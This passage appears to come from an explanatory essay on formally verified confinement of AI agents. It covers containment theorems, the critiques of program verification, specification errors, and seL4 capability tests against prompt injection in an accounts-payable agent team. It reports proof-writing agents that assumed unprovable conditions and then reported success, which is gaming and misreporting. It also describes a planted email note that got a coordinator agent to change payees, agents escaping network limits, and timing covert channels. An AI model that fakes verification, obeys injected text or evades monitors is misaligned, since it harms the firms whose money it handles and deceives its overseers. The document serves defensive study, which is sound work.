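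Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this research with £59 million. Dalrymple launched the agency's programme and is now its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs it, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

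In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's second thesis, Ammann writes that a timely international consensus of this kind has become less likely. AI had also improved faster than the programme's planners expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the abilities the programme had intended to develop.

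The programme is now applying its work to cybersecurity first. Dalrymple proposed a formally verified firewall as a demonstration, because power grids and water systems now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. ARIA cancelled a planned funding round for the control of physical systems. In mid-2026, it invited teams to build and verify security-critical software or to test such software by attacking it. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

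ARIA now mainly funds software that can withstand attacks, including attacks by AI, and spends less on confining AI systems. Ammann attributes the change to politics and the pace of progress, so it isn't evidence against the mathematics. It does show that, in practice, a gatekeeper protects only against the AI systems that somebody places behind it. Ammann also leaves open how much the programme can gain from AI agents if they turn out to be poorly aligned or unreliable.

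### An agent that may request anything

Moon and Varshney (2026) offer a theorem about confinement and a worked example in *Containment Verification*. They verify the agent framework, the software that carries out the model's requests, and leave the model unverified. They compare this with a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control is lost, whatever the cause.

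They work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In their code the language model is a method with no body. For the invoice agent, it might look like this:

```dafny
datatype Action = Pay(account: string, cents: nat)
                | Ask(question: string)
                | Stop

method {:extern} NextAction() returns (a: Action)
```

The first statement lists the kinds of action the agent can request. The second declares that code outside the verified program will supply the agent's next action. Dafny cannot analyze that code, so it can assume only that the result is some `Action`. Any proof about the framework must therefore hold for payments of any amount, to any account, in any order. This treatment is called *havoc*. The same proof covers a highly capable model, a broken one and one that a thief controls, because all three return values of the same type.

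*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to controlling a battery. Whatever proposes the actions is "free to be arbitrarily capable – and arbitrarily wrong", while a small trusted core provides every guarantee. One language model proposed actions that broke the battery's constraints in 98% of episodes, so the safety had to come from the core.

### The containment theorem

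Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a *labelled transition system*. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a set of events, a starting state, and a rule for which steps are possible. A step can be written

s —a/e→ s′

which means that when the agent requests action a in state s, the system may emit event e and move to state s′. The event is what reaches the outside world. If the system refuses an action, the event is one with no effect. Every action must lead to at least one step, so no request can leave the system without a defined response. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true of the acceptable steps and false of the others.

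The proof uses two such systems. An abstract model describes the intended behaviour simply, and a concrete model describes how the framework operates. In the invoice example, the abstract state could contain a set of registered accounts, while the concrete state contains a sorted table and the data used to search it. The notation p ~ c means that the abstract state p correctly describes the concrete state c, which in this example means that the set and the table contain the same accounts.

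The concrete model *refines* the abstract one if three conditions hold:

- **R1.** The two starting states match: p₀ ~ c₀.
- **R2.** Whenever p ~ c and the concrete model can take a step c —a/e→ c′, the abstract model can take a step p —a/f→ p′ for the same action, where the events e and f match and p′ ~ c′.
- **R3.** Whenever two steps match in this way and the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

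Suppose a bug makes the table search report that an unregistered account is present. The concrete model would emit a payment, but the abstract model would have no matching step because the account isn't in its set. R2 would fail, and Dafny would reject the proof.

The theorem has one more premise, A1: the abstract model satisfies its policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions. If A1 and R1 to R3 hold, then every step of the concrete model satisfies the concrete policy, whatever agent is choosing the actions. The proof is by induction:

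1. Take any agent and any run of the concrete model that it could produce.
2. By R1, the two models start in matching states.
3. Suppose they still match after some number of steps. The agent requests its next action and the concrete model takes a step. By R2, the abstract model can take a matching step on the same action, so the states match again afterwards.
4. Repeating this builds a run of the abstract model that uses exactly the agent's own sequence of actions. By A1, each step in it satisfies the abstract policy.
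5. By R3, each step of the original run satisfies the concrete policy.

The proof does not depend on the agent's intelligence or motives, because it uses only the agent's sequence of actions, and A1 covers every sequence. Dafny has checked the argument for the framework that Moon and Varshney verified. The theorem is short, and most of the work is in showing that its premises hold for a particular framework.

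*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that test websites for weaknesses. In its example, a client permits up to 10,000 read-only requests to its own site. A monitor checks each request against the permitted targets, actions, budget and recipients of data. If a planted instruction leads the agent to try to send its findings to another site, the monitor blocks the request because that site is out of scope.

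Their proof is even simpler. The monitor's record of permitted events starts empty, and only events that pass every check are added, so the record never contains a violation. The theorem, which was checked with the proof assistant Lean, assumes nothing about the agent's behaviour. David and colleagues do assume that the monitor sees every effect before it happens and receives an accurate description of it. They exclude timing channels and information hidden inside permitted messages.

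### The verified framework

Both theorems concern mathematical models. To apply theirs to working software, Moon and Varshney chose PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework. A PocketFlow application is a graph whose nodes do tasks such as reading a file. After each task, the framework follows the connection whose label matches the action the node returned. Larger frameworks such as LangChain have a similar core loop.

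The verified version gives the agent four kinds of action. Its policy lets the agent read only files inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. Dafny translated the verified code into Python, and Moon and Varshney then sent the Python program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions. The program recorded only permitted events.

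Claude models wrote the specifications, formal models and proofs for two small applications, with two runs per application. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds to check the proof for any one path through an application. All the proofs passed, though part of one specification constrained nothing.

The three rules would not protect a company's money, because they allow the agent to pay anybody if `sendMoney` is an approved tool. The theorem permits stricter policies, because Π can refer to an action's arguments. The company could add a rule that each payment must go to an account on the register, and then prove that its framework enforces this.

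The guarantee is strongest when the agent has only a few, precisely defined actions. Moon and Varshney warn that an action such as "run this shell command" undermines it, because one command can do almost anything on the computer. A better filter cannot completely solve this problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that when danger depends on what a program does, no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones.

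A filter can still be useful even if it sometimes refuses harmless actions. *Tether* (2026) enforces policies verified in Lean on coding agents that run arbitrary shell commands. It monitors programs' requests to the operating system and infers the agent's actions from them. On two benchmarks, it caught every violation while wrongly flagging 2.3% to 5.0% of harmless runs. These figures cover only runs whose actions it could model, so they don't show how it would handle other actions.

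### What Moon and Varshney trust

Moving from the concrete model to a deployed agent requires what Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*, the assumption that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified action interface and corresponds to an event in the model. FORGE also depends on the first condition, complete mediation.

They list what a deployed system has to trust:

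- the concrete policy
- the relations that match abstract states and events to concrete ones
- effect exclusivity
- the code that turns the model's raw text into an `Action` and passes it to the framework
- Dafny's verifier and compiler

The list does not include the language model, its training, its prompts or how it chooses actions. The operating system and the hardware are also missing, but only because effect exclusivity covers them. Moon and Varshney say that bugs in either are outside the formal guarantee, and they recommend a sandbox as a second barrier. The concrete model also omits timing, side channels and the effects of running several tasks at once.

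They name three sources of failure. The refinement proof may fail, in which case Dafny rejects it. An effect may bypass the modelled interface. Or the policy may not capture what people intended.

A failed proof is the least worrying, because developers learn of it before they deploy anything. An effect that bypasses the interface means the machine is not as described, and an inadequate policy means the specification is not enough to meet the requirement. The list omits errors in Dafny itself, even though Dafny is in the trusted base. It also omits false assumptions about the surroundings. For example, if a fraudster persuaded a clerk to change a register, the verified framework could pay the fraudster while the theorem still held.

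### What a more capable agent can change

In the abstract of *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney describe the guarantee as "invariant to model capability over the modeled typed action boundary". The restriction to that boundary matters as much as the invariance. Inside the boundary, the claim is correct, because A1 and R1 to R3 are facts about two mathematical models, and replacing the agent with a more capable one cannot make them false.

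Effect exclusivity, however, can depend on the agent's capability, because it concerns every effect available to the agent. Suppose the code that reads the model's output has an undiscovered bug, and a certain long string of characters makes it run whatever instructions the sender chooses. A weak model will probably never produce that string, so in practice all its effects pass through the verified interface. A stronger model running with the same code would be much more likely to work out the string and escape.

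Moon and Varshney argue that ordinary sandboxes are less reliable than verified frameworks. They cite Copy Fail, a flaw that let a program gain powers it should not have and lay undiscovered in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade. The example also counts against their own guarantee, because a verified framework running on Linux depends on the same kernel. A narrow interface helps because an agent that can only read certain files and call certain tools has fewer ways to reach such a flaw than one that can run its own programs.

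| Premise | What it assumes about the agent | How a more capable agent could matter |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and R1–R3 hold | Nothing, apart from the type of its actions | It couldn't, once the proof is valid |
| Every effect passes through the interface | It has no other way to act | It could find and exploit a way around |
| The model's text becomes a valid `Action` | Its text cannot subvert the code that reads it | It could craft text that exploits a bug |
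| The policy captures what people want | Nothing directly | It could find harmful actions that the policy allows |
| The verifier and compiler are correct | Nothing directly | It could exploit an error if it also writes the code or proofs |

A more capable agent can therefore make harm more likely even though the theorem remains true. Moon and Varshney have a good reply when they compare their method with alignment training, which relies on learned behaviour that nobody can yet verify. The premises they leave unproved mostly concern ordinary software, which people can inspect, test and repair, and those repairs stay in place when the model is replaced. Critics of formal confinement answer that the proof has only moved the risk to those premises.

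### Agents that prove their own programs

Moon and Varshney prove the framework safe once, before the agent starts work. *Formal confinement* is closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-carrying code. In formal confinement, the agent can affect the world only by submitting a program with a proof that the program meets a human-written specification. A checker rejects anything without a valid proof.

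The agent has to produce a proof as well as a program, which adds to the cost. A company might readily pay this for a program that handles thousands of invoices, because the proof covers every run. The expense would be harder to justify for a script that the agent uses only once.

The design's developers concede that a sufficiently capable AI could probably escape through *side channels*, which are physical or timing effects that the specification doesn't describe. They regard formal verification as one of several layers of defence, and they are betting that AI will become very good at writing proofs before it becomes capable enough to escape.

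## The view that a proof only moves the risk, and the replies

Most critics of formal confinement accept theorems like Moon and Varshney's. They object that a proof replaces the question of whether the program is safe with the equally hard question of whether the specification, the surrounding code and the assumptions are right. The objection is decades older than AI agents.

### Proofs that nobody reads

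De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians don't come to believe a theorem by checking every step of a formal proof. They tell colleagues about it, restate it and use it in their own work, and mistakes come to light along the way. In one of the paper's examples, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group's proof could be faulted. Opinion shifted only when a third group produced another proof that agreed with the Americans. The argument about programs runs:

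1. A proof earns trust only when a community reads, retells and reuses it.
2. Verifications of programs are so long and tedious that nobody will do this.
3. Therefore verifications cannot make anyone more confident in a program.

De Millo and colleagues also imagined an automatic verifier that takes 300 lines of code and returns a 20,000-line verification with the message "VERIFIED". They thought that trusting the verifier would be blind faith, and that no real program would ever receive that message.

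That prediction was wrong, as seL4 and OSS-Verify show. The first premise is weaker too, because people can trust an unread proof if they trust the checker. Communities have also formed around machine-checked proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants formalised the prime number theorem in Lean and produced lemmas that anyone can reuse. But few outsiders will study one company's payment rules, so a mistake in them may go unnoticed for longer.

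The paper still provokes strong feelings. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) recalls that this charge came up when an editor chose the paper for a book of classics. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, Omohundro says the paper set computer science back by decades.

Some of its other arguments have lasted better. A requirement is informal and a program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. A proof that a program matches its specification is also worth less if the same person keeps adjusting both until they agree. This applies to Moon and Varshney's experiments, in which Claude models wrote both the specifications and the proofs.

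De Millo and colleagues also describe a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so any failure is severe. Their example is Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, whose designers made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified.

### What a model leaves out

In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles. The moon had risen, and it was reflecting the station's radar signals. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asks whether a proof of the software would have prevented the false alarm. Smith sees no reason to think so, because the designers had not considered the moon and a specification would probably have omitted it too. The general argument is:

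1. A proof of correctness shows that a program agrees with its specification.
2. Both are written in terms of a model of the world, and every model leaves things out.
3. The computer acts in the world itself, where the omissions can matter.
4. Therefore a proof cannot guarantee that the program will do what people intend.

Smith proposes describing such proofs as proofs of "relative consistency" instead of correctness. If a specification asks for two numbers A and B whose product is C, a program can satisfy it by always answering 1 and C. If the specification then forbids 1, the program can answer −1 and −C. A programmer could soon make all the corrections this specification needs, but Smith doubts that anyone could do the same for a refrigerator. A contract that fixes its temperature, volume and price would still allow it to fling projectiles when someone opens the door.

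The argument is sound, but its third premise is only that omissions *can* matter, and how often they do depends on the subject. Smith accepts that models work best in "systematic domains", such as warehouse inventories, where people have defined the relevant objects and relationships in advance. A register of suppliers is such a domain, unlike the suppliers' honesty.

Smith also foresaw that designers might be tempted to specify only the machine's own actions, since nobody can specify how its human operators will behave. They would then prove that the machine raises a voltage when it should, but not that it launches a missile only if an attack is real. The rule that every payment order must name a registered account is narrow in the same way. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes a stronger claim, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that "virtually all accidents involving software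 stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, better proofs of code would prevent few accidents.

### Proofs and physical machines

Smith's concern is the world outside the computer. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, raises a problem with the computer itself:

1. Deductive proof applies to logical structures, such as algorithms.
2. A program is a causal model of such a structure, so what it does when it runs depends on physical events.
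3. Only experience can show how a physical system will behave.
4. Therefore no proof can completely guarantee a program's performance.

Fetzer (1990) states the third premise explicitly in an online discussion two years later. He accepts that people might run a video game based on a formal assessment alone, but insists on testing anything as serious as radiation therapy.

In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) refutes in a few lines the claim that program verification is impossible. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, every program satisfies it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes a single step. Verification is therefore possible. But because this specification is vacuous, the proof guarantees nothing about performance, so the argument does not refute the narrower claim that a proof cannot guarantee how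 a machine will perform.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives a more practical answer. Programmers always assume that the hardware, operating system and compiler work. Each assumption needs attention, but not necessarily a formal proof, and a company can test its processors or keep a spare. Fetzer also says that program verification can exist as a branch of applied mathematics, and that reading leaves little to dispute. In the reference model's terms, the program meets S *if* the machine is as M describes, and no proof can remove that condition, as is also true of an engineer's calculations for a bridge.

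### The objection applied to AI

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds tells advocates of guaranteed safe AI that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". The advocates still have to convince others that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they did threat modelling directly by listing the dangers and explaining why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

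Smith's argument also applies to threat modelling, because a list of dangers is a model too. The designers of the 1960 warning system would probably have left the moon off such a list. But threat modelling takes less work than a proof, and people don't mistake it for a guarantee.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that models have far too many weights for verification tools to handle. Ammann and Omohundro both largely agree, which is why they propose checking a model's outputs instead. Hatfield-Dodds further objects to proposals to replace general AI with verified software tools, arguing that the tools would be uncompetitive at what machine learning does best and that anyone could turn one into an agent by running it in a loop. Confinement avoids the competitiveness problem because it keeps the neural network, but it doesn't stop someone else from running the same model without an enforcement layer.

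Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs work on systems of symbols with complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack as scientists practise them. Even with complete rules, a prover would need detailed data about the starting state of whatever it modelled, such as a human body. Dickson concludes that nobody should expect strong guarantees in the near term against the most serious AI threats.

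Ammann quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but no guarantee that the spacecraft would land. Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes a particular machine, which might have a hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to one system, but acknowledges that people would also need to know that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

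### Can a world model be safe without being exact?

Ammann's main reply to Dickson is that a world model need not be complete or exact. It can be a *sound overapproximation*, which allows for everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without specifying the exact temperature. This also reduces the need for starting data, since a range of possible states can replace an exact measurement.

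Moon and Varshney treat the language model this way by allowing for every request it could make. The company could do the same for suppliers by assuming that any of them may send any invoice. But if it also assumes that a clerk may enter any account in the register, it can no longer prove that fraudsters receive nothing. To prove anything useful, the company has to assume that some events won't happen, and that assumption could be wrong.

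In a comment below Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations of this kind are feasible. Ammann's examples don't settle whether they are. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, using three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The robot can beat most human players, which shows that a simple model can be good enough for a task. But as Ammann notes, nobody has certified a limit on that model's error, so the model isn't known to be sound.

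The dispute over synthetic DNA is partly a misunderstanding. Hatfield-Dodds took Tegmark and Omohundro to want machines that prove each sequence safe for humans, which would need perhaps a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that a safety board would supply a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would only have to reject any sequence not on it. That rule is much easier to check, and it leaves the board with the hard biological judgement of which sequences are safe.

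Ammann defends a more ambitious test, meant to guarantee that a virus cannot infect people. It would model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject any virus that might enter a cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. A sequence could also do harm without helping a virus enter a cell, for example by coding for a toxin.

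### Monitors, hidden messages and the limits of the claim

Ammann cites another defence against a bad model, the framework's plan to monitor for errors and switch to a backup system. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and monitoring is a way to check the model. But the monitor has to detect the error in time. A fraudulent change to the supplier register looks like any other change, and the bank may be unable to recover a payment once it has been sent.

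Ammann also answers the worry that a clever AI could hide messages in work that passes every check. If a proof shows that only one solution is acceptable, the AI can only give that solution or decline to answer, a choice that conveys at most one bit. When several solutions are acceptable, the limit is

log₂(number of acceptable solutions) bits

An invoice agent that may pay at any minute of an eight-hour day has 480 choices, so the timing of one payment can carry almost nine bits of information. The enforcement layer can close this channel by sending every payment at noon, which applies Lampson's remedy of letting the caller decide what goes into a channel. This remedy suits routine payments better than open-ended work, and another commenter asks Ammann how much economically valuable work has a unique correct answer.

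Ammann also concedes that the framework suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots or problems that depend on what one person will do, and that it targets AI that is too dangerous for people to deal with directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles. This scope is more modest than that of Tegmark and Omohundro, whose claim covers AI of any intelligence. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the method is feasible, and about advanced AI in general when asked why it matters.

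Hatfield-Dodds also called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because Dalrymple and colleagues' paper was less than a year old. Since then, Moon and Varshney's framework and OSS-Verify have provided demonstrations for software, but we can learn little from them about physical systems. They also fit Dickson's prediction that AI would help more with proofs than with deciding what to model and specify, since OSS-Verify took its specifications from existing test programs.

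### The case for a small trusted base

Researchers in systems security usually don't claim to model the world. They accept that people must trust something and argue about what that should be. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a design called Trinity that moves trust from the language model to five components: a parser, a policy engine, a checker for information flows, the code that operates the tools, and an audit log. None may depend on a language model. Engineers can read, test and perhaps verify such code, which they cannot do with billions of weights. Hatfield-Dodds's point about weights is therefore a good reason to move the risk.

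Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why the trusted part should be deterministic. A monitor based on a language model might correctly refuse forbidden requests 99% of the time, leaving an attacker the other 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

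1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attackers can do better by learning from their failures. A deterministic monitor can also have gaps, and an attacker who finds one can exploit it every time. But engineers can reproduce the failure and permanently close the gap, whereas retraining a model doesn't guarantee that a failure won't recur.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that explicit rules can be tightened safely. If a company narrows the set of permitted actions and enforces the new rules correctly, everything it used to forbid remains forbidden. The paper also considers the objection that a capable agent will break out anyway. In an incident at OpenAI, agents got around network restrictions through a shared service meant for downloading software packages. The paper attributes this to an incomplete boundary, not to the idea of having one. This is fair, but it is little help to a company that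 can't tell whether its own boundary is complete.

Even with a small base, the policy can be hard to write. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on one issue in a software project. It should be able to write in that issue's comment box and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent needs different permissions. Nobody can write all these policies in advance, and if a language model writes them, people have to trust that model again. The invoice agent is an easier case because its job stays the same.

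### Which objections survive a narrower aim

Objections to modelling the whole world lose much of their force against a system that only checks requests at a software boundary.

| Objection | A guarantee about the world | A check at a software boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the proof | A checker can, but people must still judge a large world model | A checker can, and people can read a short policy |
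| Turning a wish into a formula is an informal step | Survives | Survives |
| Models leave things out | Survives, especially for people and biology | Survives for unlisted ways of acting, and for any claim that the rule prevents the harm |
| No proof can guarantee a physical machine | Survives | Survives, but only for the computers involved |
| Nobody can collect complete starting data | Weaker if the model uses ranges | Mostly disappears, since the check needs only the request and some records |
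| Model weights are too complex to verify | Doesn't apply if a verifier checks outputs | Doesn't apply |

The narrower aim is achievable because it guarantees less. Enforcing "pay only payees on the register" doesn't require a model of how a fraudster thinks. But the company wants to avoid losing money to fraudsters, and Smith's argument applies again as soon as somebody claims that the rule achieves this. Omohundro states another condition: proofs about software are enough if an adversary can attack only through the designed digital channels. Moon and Varshney's assumption of effect exclusivity is much the same.

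Even so, a proof removes some of the risk as well as moving it. An unverified payment system can also have a bad specification, faulty glue code and false assumptions. The proof removes most of the risk that the program breaks its specification and adds a small risk that the checker is wrong. The invented figures used earlier for the specification, the machine and glue code, and the surroundings add up to 9%. If an unverified program had a 5% chance of breaking its specification, the upper limit on the yearly risk would be 14%. With a proof and a 0.1% chance of a checker error, the limit would be 9.1%.

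People can undo this gain. If the company trusts the proof so much that it stops calling suppliers about changes to their accounts, the risk from the surroundings might rise from 4% to 9%, and the limit would be 14.1%. This is a mild form of the Titanic effect. Fraudsters may also target the clerks instead of the software, in which case some of the risk has moved.

### Five disputed questions

The two sides can agree on all of this and still disagree about how much protection a confined agent provides. Their disagreement comes down to five questions:

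- Do the rules rule out the harm? Defenders point out that people can read a short policy. Critics reply that readers easily miss what a policy leaves out.
- Is the unverified code around the proof right? Defenders expect it to be small enough to inspect. Critics expect real agents to need many tools and shared services, any of which could offer a way around the checks.
- Do the assumptions about the surroundings hold? Defenders value having them written down. Critics worry most about the ones nobody thought to write down.
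- Does the checker withstand an agent that searches for its errors? Defenders rely on checkers that are small or widely used. Critics note that an agent can try far more strange programs than a human programmer would ever write.
- Can audits find the gaps before an attacker or the agent does? If so, moving risk out of a neural network and into rules and ordinary code is a real improvement, because people can repair what they find there. If not, the company may only have become more confident.

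## Whether the rules rule out the harm

A checker can establish that a program meets its specification, but people have to judge whether meeting it would prevent the harm. They have misjudged this in verified software when the specification was incorrect, vacuous, or incomplete. An incorrect specification states something other than what its writers intended. A vacuous one constrains nothing that can occur. An incomplete one leaves out something that matters, even though everything it states is right.

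### Wrong specifications in verified software

Amazon Web Services builds many of its C libraries on aws-c-common, which its engineers verified with 169 short proofs, each about a single function. Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting the proofs to other tools. In *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), they report finding no new bugs in the library but several in the specifications, three of which had been there for at least two years.

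One incorrect specification was for a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the result is too large. The specification tested whether *adding* the numbers would overflow. Multiplying 2⁶³ by 2 overflows, for example, but adding them does not. The mistake stayed hidden because somebody had limited one input to zero or the largest possible number to make the proof run faster, and the wrong test passes for both values. AWS's correction is also weak because, during verification, the proof tool's own overflow test replaces the library's multiplication code. The proof therefore compares that test with itself and does not check the code that customers run.

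Another specification was vacuous. A check on a priority queue ran only if a number was both below one limit and at or above a higher one, which is impossible. The condition used "and" where it needed "or". AWS's coverage report showed that the check never ran, but apparently nobody noticed.

A third mistake was in the definition of a valid memory buffer. The definition required enough memory for the bytes in use, not for the buffer's full capacity, so it accepted an empty buffer whose listed capacity was above zero but which had no memory. When Priya and colleagues reported this, AWS reviewed all its proofs made with the same tool and fixed many other problems.

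These errors did no known harm, since the library's code was mostly sound. But AWS re-ran the proofs whenever the code changed, and they passed for years without exposing the mistakes. Researchers have also found specification bugs in verified distributed systems and in the cryptographic library libcrux.

*The Prover Is the Judge* describes incomplete specifications in software that AI agents wrote and verified. The project contains nearly 78,000 lines of cryptographic and network code in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof. The prover established all 49,280 required conditions, called proof obligations, yet the code still had serious faults.

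One fault was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that is meant to resist quantum computers and comes in several sizes. The agent's code always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. That size passed both its proof and its tests, and only the published test answers for the larger sizes exposed the error. The study calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. However, it also lists FrodoKEM as proved only to be free of run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside a buffer. The proof therefore didn't cover which encoding was right, so the specification was incomplete.

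Another fault affected SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The standard derives each key by hashing four items in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The prover accepted the code because the formal specification didn't include the order. A test connection to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, appeared to succeed because the opening exchange doesn't depend on these keys, but the first encrypted packet failed. The proofs also didn't cover timing. A program can compute the right answer and still reveal a secret through how long it takes, so the project had to measure timing separately.

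The agents sometimes weakened what they had to prove. While working on ML-KEM, another encryption scheme, an agent could not prove certain conditions, so it told the prover to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and new instructions prohibited such assumptions. The agent then began excluding stretches of code from proof. The project could not ban all exclusions, because code that handles network connections legitimately needs them.

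### Permissions enforced by a verified kernel

A confined agent's specification is the set of permissions or policies that limit it. It can be wrong in the same ways, and an attacker may be looking for whatever it omits. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) provides unusually clear evidence of this because enforcement never failed in its tests.

Alhindi runs each agent and each tool in a separate compartment on the seL4 microkernel. An agent can call a tool or pass work to another agent only if the builder granted it the necessary capability before the system started. The kernel refuses every other attempt, whatever the language model outputs. A builder can also divide a tool into functions with separate capabilities, so that one agent can approve payments and another can make them, but neither can do both. The kernel attaches an unchangeable number to each call that identifies the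 calling agent, so a hijacked agent cannot approve a payment in another's name. The prototype is a debug build on an emulated processor, which seL4's proofs do not cover, so the results are evidence about the permissions and not about a verified deployment.

Alhindi tested the system on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model. Prompt injections succeeded 48% of the time when the agent held capabilities for every function, and 7% of the time when it held only those the user's task required. The model still made 2,095 calls to functions for which the agent held no capability, and the kernel refused them all. Without an attack, the restricted agent completed 58% of tasks and the unrestricted one 68%. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily miss a real loss of that size.

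Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call an attack needed. With all functions available, the script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. Restricting capabilities stopped 181 of those attacks, but 67 (27%) still succeeded. The 27% is a better measure of which attacks the permissions allow, since the 7% depends partly on GPT-4o mini failing to carry out attacks that were possible. If a more capable model obeyed the planted instructions, the attack success rate could be closer to 27%.

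In both tests, every successful attack used only functions that the user's task needed. About half of the successful attacks on the model used `send_money`. The agent had this capability so that it could pay a bill, but it paid the attacker instead. The capability did not limit who could receive the money, so even a perfect kernel would have allowed these payments.

The permissions were also a best case, because Alhindi took them from the benchmark's model solution to each task. A company would usually have to grant permissions before it knew the tasks, and it would probably grant more.

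### An accounts-payable team

Alhindi's main example is a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. Alhindi checks the team against Meta's "Rule of Two", a rule of thumb for limiting prompt injection. It holds that an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: read untrusted text (U), access private data (P), and change something or send something out (C).

| Agent | Job | Properties | How a supplier's text can reach it |
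|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Reads suppliers' emails | U | Directly |
| Invoice | Checks invoices against the firm's records and writes notes in a shared ledger | P, C | From the email agent |
| Coordinator | Divides up the work and keeps the bank's list of payees | P, C | From the invoice agent |
| Approval | Approves payments | P, C | Through the ledger |
| Payment | Makes payments | P, C | Through the ledger |

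Each agent keeps the rule on its own, but together they break it because they pass text to one another. Alhindi's check follows the text through the whole team. Let R(U) be the agents that untrusted text can reach, and R(P) the agents that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if

some agent in R(U) ∩ R(P) also has property C

All the agents except the email agent meet this condition. The rule for single agents was incomplete because it ignored the connections between them.

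To test whether this mattered in practice, Alhindi sent the team an email from a supplier's usual address, with a genuine invoice attached, saying that the supplier had a new bank account. A note in the email told any AI assistant to update the account before approving the invoice. It claimed that the firm's owner had confirmed the change by phone, but dated the call five days after the email. In 23 of 40 runs, the email and invoice agents passed the note on to the coordinator. In 7 runs, the coordinator changed the supplier's account, and in one of these it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers.

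No money reached the attacker during the test, because the team had approved each invoice with the old account before the change. But suppose the company enforces the rule "pay only payees on the register", and the supplier sends another genuine invoice a month later. The payment agent looks up the supplier, finds the attacker's account and pays it. This payment meets the specification because the account is on the register. The FORGE rule from earlier would also allow it, because that rule blocks tainted payments only when the account is not on the register.

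In the reference model's terms, an assumption about the surroundings has become false: the account on the register no longer belongs to the supplier listed beside it. But here the confined agent made it false. The company can't safely treat the register as part of the surroundings if the agent can change it, so the specification has to cover those changes too. In FORGE's notation, one more rule would do this:

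```
Deny(a) :- ChangePayee(a), Tainted(a).
```

A rule could block any change to the supplier register that untrusted text may have influenced. But after reading an invoice, the coordinator agent could no longer update a supplier's bank account details, even if the supplier really had changed banks. A person would have to make the change, and a fraudster could try to deceive that person instead.

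Alhindi used a different remedy, replacing the email agent with a simple parser that contains no language model and passes on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 runs of the redesigned team, the note reached no agent and no account changed. That result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%, but a stronger reason to trust the design is that no model ever reads the note. The remedy suits invoices because the team needs only a few fixed fields. It would not help a team that has to summarise customers' complaints, and even the redesigned team could approve a false invoice.

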